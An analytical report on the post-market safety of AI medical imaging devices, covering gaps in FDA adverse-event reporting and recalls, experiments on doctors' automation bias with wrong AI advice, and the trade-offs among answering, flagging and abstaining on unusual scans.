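The reporter fills in a form with the product's name, the date, codes for the type of problem and a written account. FDA staff review the report and remove trade secrets and personal details before publishing it. They also remove the names of the hospital and the reporter, according to the FDA's *MDR Data Files*, so an outsider can't tell whether ten reports came from ten hospitals or one. If a hospital and a manufacturer report the same event, MAUDE holds two records of it.

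The published form has fields for the patient's age, sex, weight, race and ethnicity, but none for the scan, the software's score, the alert threshold or unusual anatomy. A reader learns that a patient had a horseshoe kidney only if someone mentioned it in the written account.

The FDA lets certain manufacturers group malfunctions into summary reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study that found serious gaps in these reports. In 57% of them, the manufacturer had identified no problem with the device or its use. In 11%, it had wrongly recorded several events as one, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covered devices of all kinds, but more than half of AI devices qualify for summary reporting.

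### A new database with the same rules

In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single database meant to replace seven older ones, including MAUDE. The agency planned to move device reports into AEMS by the end of May.

Sources disagree about whether it met that date. A trade guide by Chen (2026), published on 4 June, describes the move as complete. But *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), from mid-July, still describes MAUDE as updated monthly. The FDA's download page, which already lists 1.4 million records for 2026, describes the move as upcoming. The old and new systems may have run side by side for a time.

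The launch of AEMS matters little for atypical patients. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), AEMS should publish reports faster, go back to 1986 and let users sort and graph the results, but its launch did not change what companies have to report. The database still won't include a missed cancer that nobody reported.

### Mostly machines, microbes and blood sugar

Between January 2015 and October 2021, MAUDE received at least 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 (69%). In 218 reports (82%), the problem arose while the device was acquiring data, before any algorithm could analyse it. Most of these were mechanical failures, such as a scanner arm that moved by itself or a machine that stopped mid-scan.

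Only 25 of the 266 reports attributed the problem to an algorithm's output. These problems ranged from inaccurate bladder measurements to a contraceptive app's incorrect ovulation predictions. Only one of the 266 reports concerned a detection aid.

Only 18 reports (7%) involved problems with how people used a device, but patients came to harm in 10 of them (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems (13%). In one case, a user replaced the manufacturer's settings on a heart ultrasound with their own. The scan did not show a badly leaking valve, and the patient later died, though nobody could tell how much the delay had contributed. In five other cases, people having heart attacks got a normal reading from a home heart monitor that was not designed to detect heart attacks.

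A manufacturer has to report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but it may never learn of a user's harmless mistake. Harmless mistakes are therefore probably missing from the 18, which raises the share with harm. For this reason, the percentages don't show that misuse is four times as dangerous as a fault.

Babic and colleagues studied a longer period, 2010 to 2023, and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices. The two devices with the most reports do not analyse scans. One is a system that identifies microbes grown from patients' samples (319 reports), and the other is a home blood glucose monitor (275). Together they account for 63% of the reports.

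The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. That conflicts with the paper's own table, in which the four largest product categories account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. By either figure, the reports are heavily concentrated.

Triage software for scans (FDA product code QAS) accounts for two of the 943 reports, one classed as a malfunction and one as an injury. In the Geneva audit alone, a triage product missed 53 bleeds. Those misses would probably not have appeared in MAUDE even if the hospital had been in the United States, because the software played no part in the patients' care.

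A more recent but less reliable count, Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, found no reports or recalls for 244 stand-alone AI products, including 83 triage products and nine fracture detectors. Babic and colleagues had found two reports about triage software, so the consultancy's search must have missed some. Hardian Health also advises companies on regulation, which gives it an interest in the subject. Still, both counts found almost no reports about triage software.

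The FDA wrote to healthcare providers about programs that look for blocked arteries in the brain. It warned that some users might not know the products' intended use and that misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. None of the 266 earlier reports concerned one of these programs.

### What the forms leave out

Many of the reports that do exist are incomplete. Babic and colleagues compared AI devices with medical devices in general.

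| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The locations are missing because that field is in a section of the form for hospitals and importers, and manufacturers file most of the reports. "Location" here means a type of place, such as a radiology department or the patient's home. Of the 266 earlier reports, 241 came from manufacturers and only 11 from hospitals and similar facilities. The other gaps are harder to excuse, though some customers stop answering the manufacturer's questions.

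MAUDE sorts reports into malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and these categories can also mislead. Both deaths in the data involved users of the glucose monitor, and the person who reported each death did not think the monitor was responsible. Someone who counted the reports by category without reading them would attribute two deaths to AI devices, which the evidence doesn't support.

### A false negative from HeartFlow

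One of the clearest diagnostic errors in MAUDE involves HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate how well blood flows through the heart's arteries. In January 2019, a hospital patient had the analysis, got a negative result, and later developed serious chest pain. Another CT scan showed that the first result was a false negative, and doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which they pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries.

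HeartFlow investigated and concluded that an analyst had made a mistake and that the software had worked properly. Babic and colleagues therefore consider "injury" the wrong category and treat the case as a sign of over-reporting. But the rule also covers user error, and the patient did receive a wrong result from the product, so reporting it seems right. The more useful criticism is that the category doesn't show whether the software or a person made the error, which matters a great deal for preventing similar errors.

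It's unclear from the account whether this patient's arteries were unusual. If they were, the report would be evidence about atypical anatomy, but nobody could find it by searching for that topic.

HeartFlow's product category had 101 reports by the end of 2023, about fifty times as many as triage software. The difference doesn't measure relative danger, because a company that looks for errors would report more of them than one that doesn't. Hardian Health credits HeartFlow with regularly reviewing its own results and reporting possible false negatives. The FDA warns against using the reports to calculate rates, compare products or follow changes over time, partly because nobody records how often each device is used.

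### When is a wrong answer a malfunction?

Suppose that software gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. Babic and colleagues argue that this is not evidence of a malfunction, since one in five patients given a correct 80% will not have the disease. An error in the probabilities only becomes visible across a group of patients. If the software gave 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 had the disease, its probabilities would clearly be wrong. MAUDE takes reports one event at a time, so it cannot capture this kind of error.

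Atypical patients make the problem worse because they are scattered across hospitals. For example, 50 hospitals might each have one patient with a shadow on the lung that looks like pneumonia. The software gives each patient a 1% chance of cancer, but five have it. If the 1% were accurate, five or more cancers would turn up only about once in 7,000 such groups, so the software is almost certainly underestimating the risk. But each hospital sees only its own patient, so 45 see a correct result and the other five see what looks like bad luck.

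The argument explains the lack of malfunction reports better than it explains the lack of injury reports, because manufacturers don't only have to report malfunctions. If a wrong probability may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer has to report the event even if the software worked as its designers intended.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or if the device is now used under substantially different conditions. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar answers, and report performance for different groups. The FDA would check the quality of reports more strictly, and ideally someone independent would investigate deaths and serious injuries before the report was filed. Each device would carry a label, like the one on packaged food,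 listing the kinds of patients in its training and test data.

Comparing similar patients could be the most useful of these for unusual anatomy. A company could check whether the software's answer about cancer changes between two scans that differ mainly in one respect, such as an old rib fracture. The proposed groups are less promising because they are demographic and socioeconomic, and all of them include people with a horseshoe kidney. A label could help if it also listed who was left out, such as patients with metal implants.

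Requiring an independent investigation before filing could make the categories more accurate, but it would also delay early warnings or discourage people from sending them. The FDA could instead publish the first report promptly and add the investigation's findings later, which MAUDE already allows.

The quarterly updates also depend on what the manufacturer knows. A company can report that it has retrained its model, but it may not know that a hospital has started to scan more patients after lung surgery unless the hospital tells it.

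### The Reuters investigation

In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming, though a software fault is not necessarily a fault in the AI. The other reports could involve anything from a broken cable to a frightened patient.

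One report in MAUDE alleged that Sonio Detect, which helps analyse fetal ultrasound images, labelled structures wrongly and associated them with the wrong body parts. Few other reports in the database are as close to this subject. Reuters dates the report to June 2025 in its article but to June 2022 in a caption. The report did not allege harm to any patient. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action.

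The complaint and the reply could both be accurate. A sonographer who sees the label "arm" on a leg will probably just correct it. But the report doesn't show how often this happened or whether the fetuses were typical. If the labels were wrong mainly when a limb was missing or misplaced, the errors would occur mostly in the pregnancies where the scan matters most. Checking this would require the images, which MAUDE doesn't hold.

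The article's most serious cases involve TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes have sued. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

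The rise in reports isn't enough to establish that the AI was to blame, because more surgeons may have used the system after the change and the lawsuits may have prompted more reports. A fair comparison would need the number of operations before and after the change, and a way to tell navigation errors from surgical ones.

Reuters also reports that the FDA has fewer people to examine these questions. About 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main technical units left or lost their jobs in early 2025. The government told Reuters that it applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other devices and is still recruiting.

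### What recalls add

A recall is a company's correction or removal of a device that breaks FDA rules. The correction can be a software update, so a recall is often less drastic than it sounds. The advantage of recalls over MAUDE reports is that somebody has decided the problem was real and needed fixing.

A 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum linked 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, according to Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance*. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters describes as roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Devices whose manufacturer had reported no validation were almost twice as likely to be recalled as those with some.

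That last result makes sense, but it does not prove that testing prevents recalls, because companies that publish their tests may also design their products more carefully or sell simpler ones.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined the link again in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices in their study (4.8%), half of them within about 15 months of authorisation.

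| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The unadjusted difference in recall rates is nearly threefold. It shrank when the team adjusted for other device features, using a statistical method that pulls uncertain effects towards zero. Devices with no information about a clinical study then had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio under the model, ran from 0.84 to 3.52.

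The interval includes a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with missing studies more than tripling the risk of recall or slightly reducing it. Ren and colleagues still present the link as one of their main findings, because they had decided to count an effect if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it was in that direction. That is a much weaker standard than most medical studies use.

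A stronger result was that devices combining software with hardware had a recall rate 4.45 times that of stand-alone software, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the combined devices and 2.1% of the stand-alone ones. Hardware adds parts that can fail, and its failures are easier to notice. Anyone in the room can see a cracked panel, but a program can miss one kind of tumour without any visible sign of a fault.

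Ren and colleagues also searched for earlier or later warnings about each device, both in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search matched product and company names, so it may have missed some warnings. But if the figure is even roughly right, many devices with a known problem had no other warnings, so a lack of warnings doesn't show that a device is free of problems.

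Recalls can also miss failures that affect atypical patients. A manufacturer can recall software that crashes or gives wrong measurements, but software can meet its specification for cancers overall while missing nearly every cancer of one rare type.

### Following one missed cancer

A hypothetical 62-year-old man with a cough has a chest X-ray that shows a hazy patch, caused by a form of lung cancer that resembles pneumonia. The hospital's software for marking suspected cancers marks nothing, the radiologist reports pneumonia, and the man goes home with antibiotics.

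At this point nobody knows there is anything to report. If the radiologist had recognised the cancer, there would still be no report, because the man would have come to no harm and users expect software with a sensitivity below 100% to miss an occasional case.

The cough does not improve. Four months later he sees a specialist at another hospital, where a CT scan and a biopsy reveal the cancer. The second hospital has the first X-ray and its written report, but the report need not mention that software analysed the X-ray, and software that finds nothing leaves no mark on the image. The second hospital's doctors have no reason to suspect an AI error, and they may not tell the first hospital about the diagnosis.

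If the first hospital does find out, it will probably review the radiologist's reading. For it to check what the software did too, someone would have to think of doing so, and the hospital would need to have kept the software's output.

If someone does check, they have to judge whether the four-month delay was a serious injury and whether the software contributed to it. A colleague could reasonably say that the radiologist would have missed the cancer anyway. The hospital has a duty to report only if they decide that the software may have contributed. It must then tell the manufacturer, but the staff may not know that.

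The manufacturer now judges for itself whether the device may have contributed to a serious injury, which it would have to report. It may find that the software worked as designed, or that the software was intended to find nodules and not hazy patches. Neither finding removes the duty to report, but either could lead the company to conclude that the device did not contribute.

The effect of these steps multiplies. The percentages below are invented, and start with 1,000 patients like this one.

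| What has to happen | Share | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The first hospital learns of the cancer | 50% | 500 |
| Someone checks the software's output | 20% | 100 |
| They judge that it may have contributed to a serious injury | 20% | 20 |
| The hospital tells the manufacturer | 50% | 10 |
| The manufacturer sends a report to the FDA | 50% | 5 |

Even the five reports might be hard to recognise. One could be coded as "insufficient information", and another could describe a missed cancer without giving its type. A researcher would have to read the written accounts to learn that all five concerned the same rare disease, and would still not know about the other 995 patients.

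### What silence in MAUDE means

A product with no reports could still have had many harmful misses, depending on what percentage of them lead to a report. If it is 0.5%, as in the example, there is a 5% chance of seeing no reports after about 600 harmful misses. If it is 5%, the chance is the same after about 58. Nobody has measured the real percentage for imaging AI, so an empty record can't be turned into an error rate.

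People report scanners that hit patients and machines that stop working because they see the failure happen and know which device caused it. If triage software often failed in such an obvious way, MAUDE would probably contain more than a couple of reports about it. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence against frequent, obvious failures, but not against missed atypical cancers, which are rare and hard to notice.

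A lack of reports is even less informative about general chatbots. Reuters, Ren and colleagues, and Babic and colleagues all started from the FDA's list of authorised AI devices, which excludes chatbots, so they would not have counted a chatbot's wrong answer about a scan even if someone had reported it.

A single report can be useful even if no one knows how many similar errors went unreported. The complaint about Sonio Detect describes a specific error, and other hospitals could check a few hundred of their own images for it in a week. The FDA could do the same with the manufacturer's help.

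## Experiments with doctors who are given wrong AI advice

Most imaging products rely on a doctor to catch their mistakes. FDA reports describe a few patients harmed by the way someone used a device, but they seldom show whether a doctor noticed that the software was wrong. Experiments can show this, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

Usually, a group of doctors reads the same scans twice, once with the software's output and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the cases. The researchers choose some scans that the software gets right and some that it gets wrong, then compare the doctors' accuracy in the two rounds. Suppose that, on the scans the software got wrong, the doctors were right 70% of the time alone and 50% with its output. The wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points, a drop that would not occur if they caught every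 software error.

Such a loss is evidence of automation bias, a person's tendency to follow a machine's output when their own judgement would have been better. A doctor may accept a false alarm, or overlook a disease because the software didn't mark it.

### Radiologists reading mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

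| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap probably overstates the bias. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the experiment had no round without AI, so the mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not apply directly to practice.

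A newer experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), does include an unaided round. It tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They interpreted 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial product from Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and scores each one. For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) without the software to 39% (five or six) with it.

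False marks did not have the same effect. On 14 mammograms of healthy women that the software wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when reading alone, but only two did after the software added three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

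Readers also searched slightly less actively for the missed cancers, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why they lost nearly half their sensitivity. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark.

All the readers did the unaided round first, so something other than the software could have changed between rounds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, also notes that the readers had little experience with the AI. With more practice, they might have learned which cancers it tends to miss or come to trust it more.

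### Normal vessels marked as aneurysms

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is the experiment that comes closest to testing atypical anatomy. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on MRI scans of 20 people's brain arteries. In ten of the scans, commercial software had marked something harmless as an aneurysm. The false marks were on five vessel loops, three funnel-shaped widenings where a branch begins, and two small penetrating arteries.

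The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, compared with 9 without it. The three specialists in brain imaging were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times. The three general radiologists were certain in 18 readings without the software and 14 with it, a difference small enough to be chance.

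The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software. Their sensitivity for aneurysms rose from 69% to 100%. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that fall could be due to chance. A hospital that removed the software to prevent false alarms would also lose the gain in sensitivity.

Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a spot the software had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. The experiment did not test aneurysms that the software missed. Many of the readers weren't worried about those because they assumed the manufacturer had designed the product to miss very little.

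### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, on estimating the percentage of tumour cells in an image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if a sample contains too little tumour. The participants judged 20 images without AI, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI estimate. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

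The team had trained the software on one of the three image collections used in the test, and it made real, substantial errors on about half the images. The team attributes these errors to dataset shift. The pathologists therefore faced the kind of mistake a model makes on slides from an unfamiliar laboratory.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 readings with AI, a participant switched sides to agree with the software. The switch corrected an error in 29 of those readings and introduced one in 38. The average error of the estimates still fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

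The team reports the 38 changes as an automation bias rate of 7%. The denominator is all readings, including those where the software was right. The rate must be higher among readings where the participant was initially right and the software was wrong. But a pathologist who estimates 27% one day might estimate 23% two weeks later without any AI. No group repeated the task without AI, so it is unclear how many of the 38 changes were due to this normal variation.

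These reversals occurred in 19 of 280 readings both with and without time pressure, but time pressure raised the average error in those readings from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. Participants also relied more on the AI estimate when they were short of time. The ten-second countdown was artificial, however, since pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of slides waiting.

### Emergency physicians looking for a collapsed lung

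Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, surveyed 231 doctors working in Turkish emergency departments, about half of them general practitioners. Each doctor saw 20 chest X-rays, 10 of which showed a pneumothorax, and said whether one was present. The doctor then saw the output of a commercial AI product and said whether to order a CT scan.

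Five of the pneumothoraces were subtle, and doctors answered "no pneumothorax" to these 339 times. Seeing the software's mark led them to reconsider and order a CT in 211 of those cases (62.2%). Every software output was correct, so the study cannot show how often wrong advice would overturn a right answer.

Across all the X-rays, the share of responses calling for a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, although 80.5% of the doctors thought such software could reduce unnecessary CT scans. Much of the rise may come from the survey's design. Before seeing the output, doctors could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure, I would order a CT", and only the last counted as wanting a scan. A doctor who spotted the pneumothorax and already wanted a CT to confirm it would therefore seem to have been persuaded by the software. For obvious pneumothoraces, CT orders rose from 2.2% to 30.0%, though doctors had already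 recognised 92.8% of them.

30.2% of the paired answers contradicted each other. Without those pairs, CT orders rose only from 11.5% to 16.7%, with almost no increase among patients who had no pneumothorax (collapsed lung).

Wrong advice can also change a decision without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested residents in breast imaging. The residents still chose a treatment plan that followed the AI's wrong risk estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct BI-RADS category. An experiment that scored only the category would have counted those cases as correct.

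### What made doctors harder to mislead

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong AI results on chest X-rays for lung cancer. In some conditions, a box marked the area where the software suspected disease, which helped the radiologists. The team also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file.

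| Condition | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Wrong AI, result kept on file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Wrong AI, result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Wrong AI, result kept on file, box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box lowered the miss rate from 33.0% to 20.7%, which was still almost eight times the rate without AI. The Lunit product also shows locations, yet the screening readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers it missed. A box can draw attention to a suspicious area, but the software draws no box when it finds nothing.

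The evidence for showing readers the software's confidence is weaker. Dratsch proposed displaying a probability with each output, according to RSNA, but his team had not tested this. Lunit's false marks had low scores, which may have helped readers dismiss the marks. None of these experiments compared readers who saw a score with readers who saw the same output without one.

Reading the scan before seeing the AI's advice barely protected radiologists from wrong advice in an experiment in Milan. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists reviewed 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and 33.9% when they read the scan first, according to AuntMinnieEurope's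 *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*.

Heatmaps showing what had influenced the AI roughly halved both figures, to about 17%. But Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Heatmaps may also make artificial errors easier to spot than real ones. If the researchers changed the category but left the heatmap alone, the two might not have matched, whereas a model that mistakes a harmless shadow for cancer will probably highlight the shadow. Pesapane still advises residents to read the scan before opening the AI output, which is easy to do, though his experiment offers only weak support for it.

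Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in most of these experiments but did not reliably remove it. The brain imaging specialists hardly changed their minds about normal vessels, but the screening readers in the UK, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still missed many more cancers when the software missed them.

### A large trial in which AI helped

These experiments deliberately include many wrong outputs. In ordinary use, good software is right far more often, and the benefits can outweigh the harm.

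*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) reports the strongest evidence of this, from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. AI-supported reading detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

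In the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading also found 71.1% of cancers in extremely dense breasts, compared with 60% for standard reading (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). These cases can be difficult, and dense tissue hid many of the cancers that commercial software missed in the audit by Woo and colleagues.

Results from other studies are more mixed. The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors’ accuracy on chest x-rays* reports that AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 5.9% in a simulation with 200 emergency doctors. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a Munich study of four commercial products, in which AI made reading faster and more confident but did not consistently improve accuracy.

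Doctors can also trust software too little. In a Stockholm screening trial, AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. When only the AI flagged a woman, clinicians recalled her 4.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist did, according to DOTmed. Some of the women flagged only by the AI presumably had cancer.

AI advice can improve average results while seriously harming a small group of patients. Suppose 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 20 of them have an atypical cancer that the software always misses. Suppose also that the software raises radiologists' sensitivity from 74% to 81% for the 980 typical cancers and lowers it from 71% to 39% for the 20 atypical ones, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists would find about 69 more typical cancers and six fewer atypical ones. Overall sensitivity would rise from 73.9% to 80.2%, close to the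 improvement in Sweden, but a woman with an atypical cancer would be nearly half as likely to have it detected.

Nobody has shown that this happened in the trial. The planned analyses compared women by age, breast density and whether the cancer was invasive, so they would not have revealed it. But an eye-tracking study suggests how one tool could have both effects. Radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* (2025). This is efficient when the cancer is in a flagged area, but it risks missing a cancer elsewhere.

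### When doctor and machine miss the same patient

None of these experiments used cases chosen because the patients were atypical. Kim and colleagues came closest, but they picked scans on which the software had raised a false alarm. The simulation with 200 emergency doctors used typical and important conditions from a training curriculum. It is therefore unclear how well doctors catch the software's errors on scans that may confuse doctors too.

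There is reason to expect doctors and AI to make the same errors, because people also overlook what they don't expect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and about 83% of the radiologists failed to notice it. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people also miss more cases of a disease as it becomes less common.

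*Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,101 brain bleeds from hospitals in Moscow. The AI missed 45 of them. The radiologists could see the AI's results and still found all 45. They missed 12 others, all of which the AI had flagged. This is encouraging evidence that radiologists can resist false reassurance from AI in daily work, though they were free to ignore the software and some may never have opened its results.

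The lack of shared misses is weaker evidence of whether the errors were related. Independent errors would produce about 0.5 shared misses on average (12 × 45 / 1,101), so finding none is unsurprising.

In the Geneva audit, the residents worked without the software's output, but they and the software missed six of the same bleeds. If their errors were independent, they would have shared about two misses (12 × 53 / 331), and the chance of sharing six or more would be less than 1 in 100. The most likely explanation is that some bleeds are hard for both people and software to detect, since many of the software's misses were thin bleeds. An atypical disease could also lead both to miss the same cases.

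A second reader is less useful when both readers tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose that 1,000 patients have cancer and 100 of the cancers are atypical. A doctor and an AI each miss 10% of the typical cancers and 80% of the atypical ones, or 170 in total. Even if their errors were independent within each group, they would miss 73 of the same cancers, because both do badly on the same 100 patients. If their errors were independent across all 1,000 patients, that number would be about 29 (17% of 17%).

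The last column of the table adds automation bias. The assumptions are that the doctor's detection rate falls by 45% when the AI marks nothing, about as much as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, and that the doctor acts on every correct mark.

| Cancers | Doctor alone misses | Doctor and AI both miss | Both miss, with automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 typical | 90 | 9 | 45 |
| 100 atypical | 80 | 64 | 71 |
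| All 1,000 | 170 | 73 | 116 |

Without automation bias, the AI prevents 90% of the doctor's misses among typical patients but only 20% among atypical ones. With automation bias, it prevents 50% and 11%. If the AI found none of the atypical cancers, a doctor with automation bias would miss 89 of them, nine more than without any software. The extra misses would occur because an unmarked scan looks like an all-clear. A model could avoid this by declining to answer and passing the scan to a person.

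## How a system should respond to an unusual scan

Declining to answer helps only if the software declines on the right scans. It is one of several possible responses, and each has drawbacks for the patient or the person reading the scan.

### Five possible responses

The man described earlier has a lung cancer that resembles pneumonia and appears as a hazy patch on his chest X-ray. Software could respond to this X-ray in five ways.

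| Response | Example | Cost to the patient | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer as usual | "Pneumonia" | The cancer may go untreated for months | No extra work, but no warning |
| Answer with stated uncertainty | "Pneumonia 80%, cancer 8%" | Harm if the percentages are wrong or the doctor ignores the 8% | Deciding which small percentages to act on |
| Describe without diagnosing | "Hazy patch, lower right lung" | Little, if the doctor knows what else it could be | Making the diagnosis unaided |
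| Flag as unusual | "Pneumonia, but this film is unusual" | Worry and extra tests if the flag is false | Checking every flag, often without a stated reason |
| Abstain | No answer, film goes to a radiologist | Delay, if radiologists are scarce | A full reading without help |

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives an extreme example of a radiology model answering as usual. The developer's staff gave the model a synthetic X-ray containing an apple-shaped object, and the model confidently called the object a prosthesis, the closest thing it had learned.

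Describing the finding works best when the cause can't be determined from the image alone. If the heart appears on the right, software could report its position, list situs inversus and a flipped film as possible explanations, and suggest looking for an older film. But a model that marks a fused kidney as two separate kidneys will probably describe it that way too.

The harm from abstention depends on what happens to the scan next. If triage software abstains, the scan keeps its ordinary place in the queue and a radiologist reads it. If the software would have reported the exam as normal on its own, abstaining sends the exam to a radiologist instead. A person using a chatbot at home may have nobody else to read the image.

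Vision-language models seldom abstain by default. They rarely answered "Unsure" about atypical anatomy in the test by Mayer and colleagues. *Dr. No* (2026) found that a small general model answered most questions about everyday pictures, whether or not the picture supported an answer. Adjusting the model's internal activations made it abstain more appropriately than a written instruction did.

### Calibrated confidence

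A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. To calibrate a finished model, developers need its raw scores on labelled scans that it did not train on. In temperature scaling, a common method, they divide every raw score by the same number, which they choose to make the percentages fit those labels. The kidney classifier described earlier turned scores of 2, 1 and 0 into a 67% probability for its top answer. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers that probability to 51% but doesn't change the answer.

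*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, 2026) tested three families of vision-language models on questions about medical images. The models were overconfident at every size, and neither step-by-step reasoning nor changing how they were asked for their confidence solved the problem. Byun recommends making calibration after training standard practice for such models.

Calibration isn't enough to decide when a model should abstain, though, because the model's confidence also has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open-weight VLMs whether single brain MRI slices showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. The main test used 1,206 slices from 150 people who had already been treated for a brain tumour. No model had any confidence threshold above which at most 5% of its answers were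 wrong. With an error limit of 10%, Gemma 4 12B could have answered 24% of the slices, and no other model could have answered more than 2.5%.

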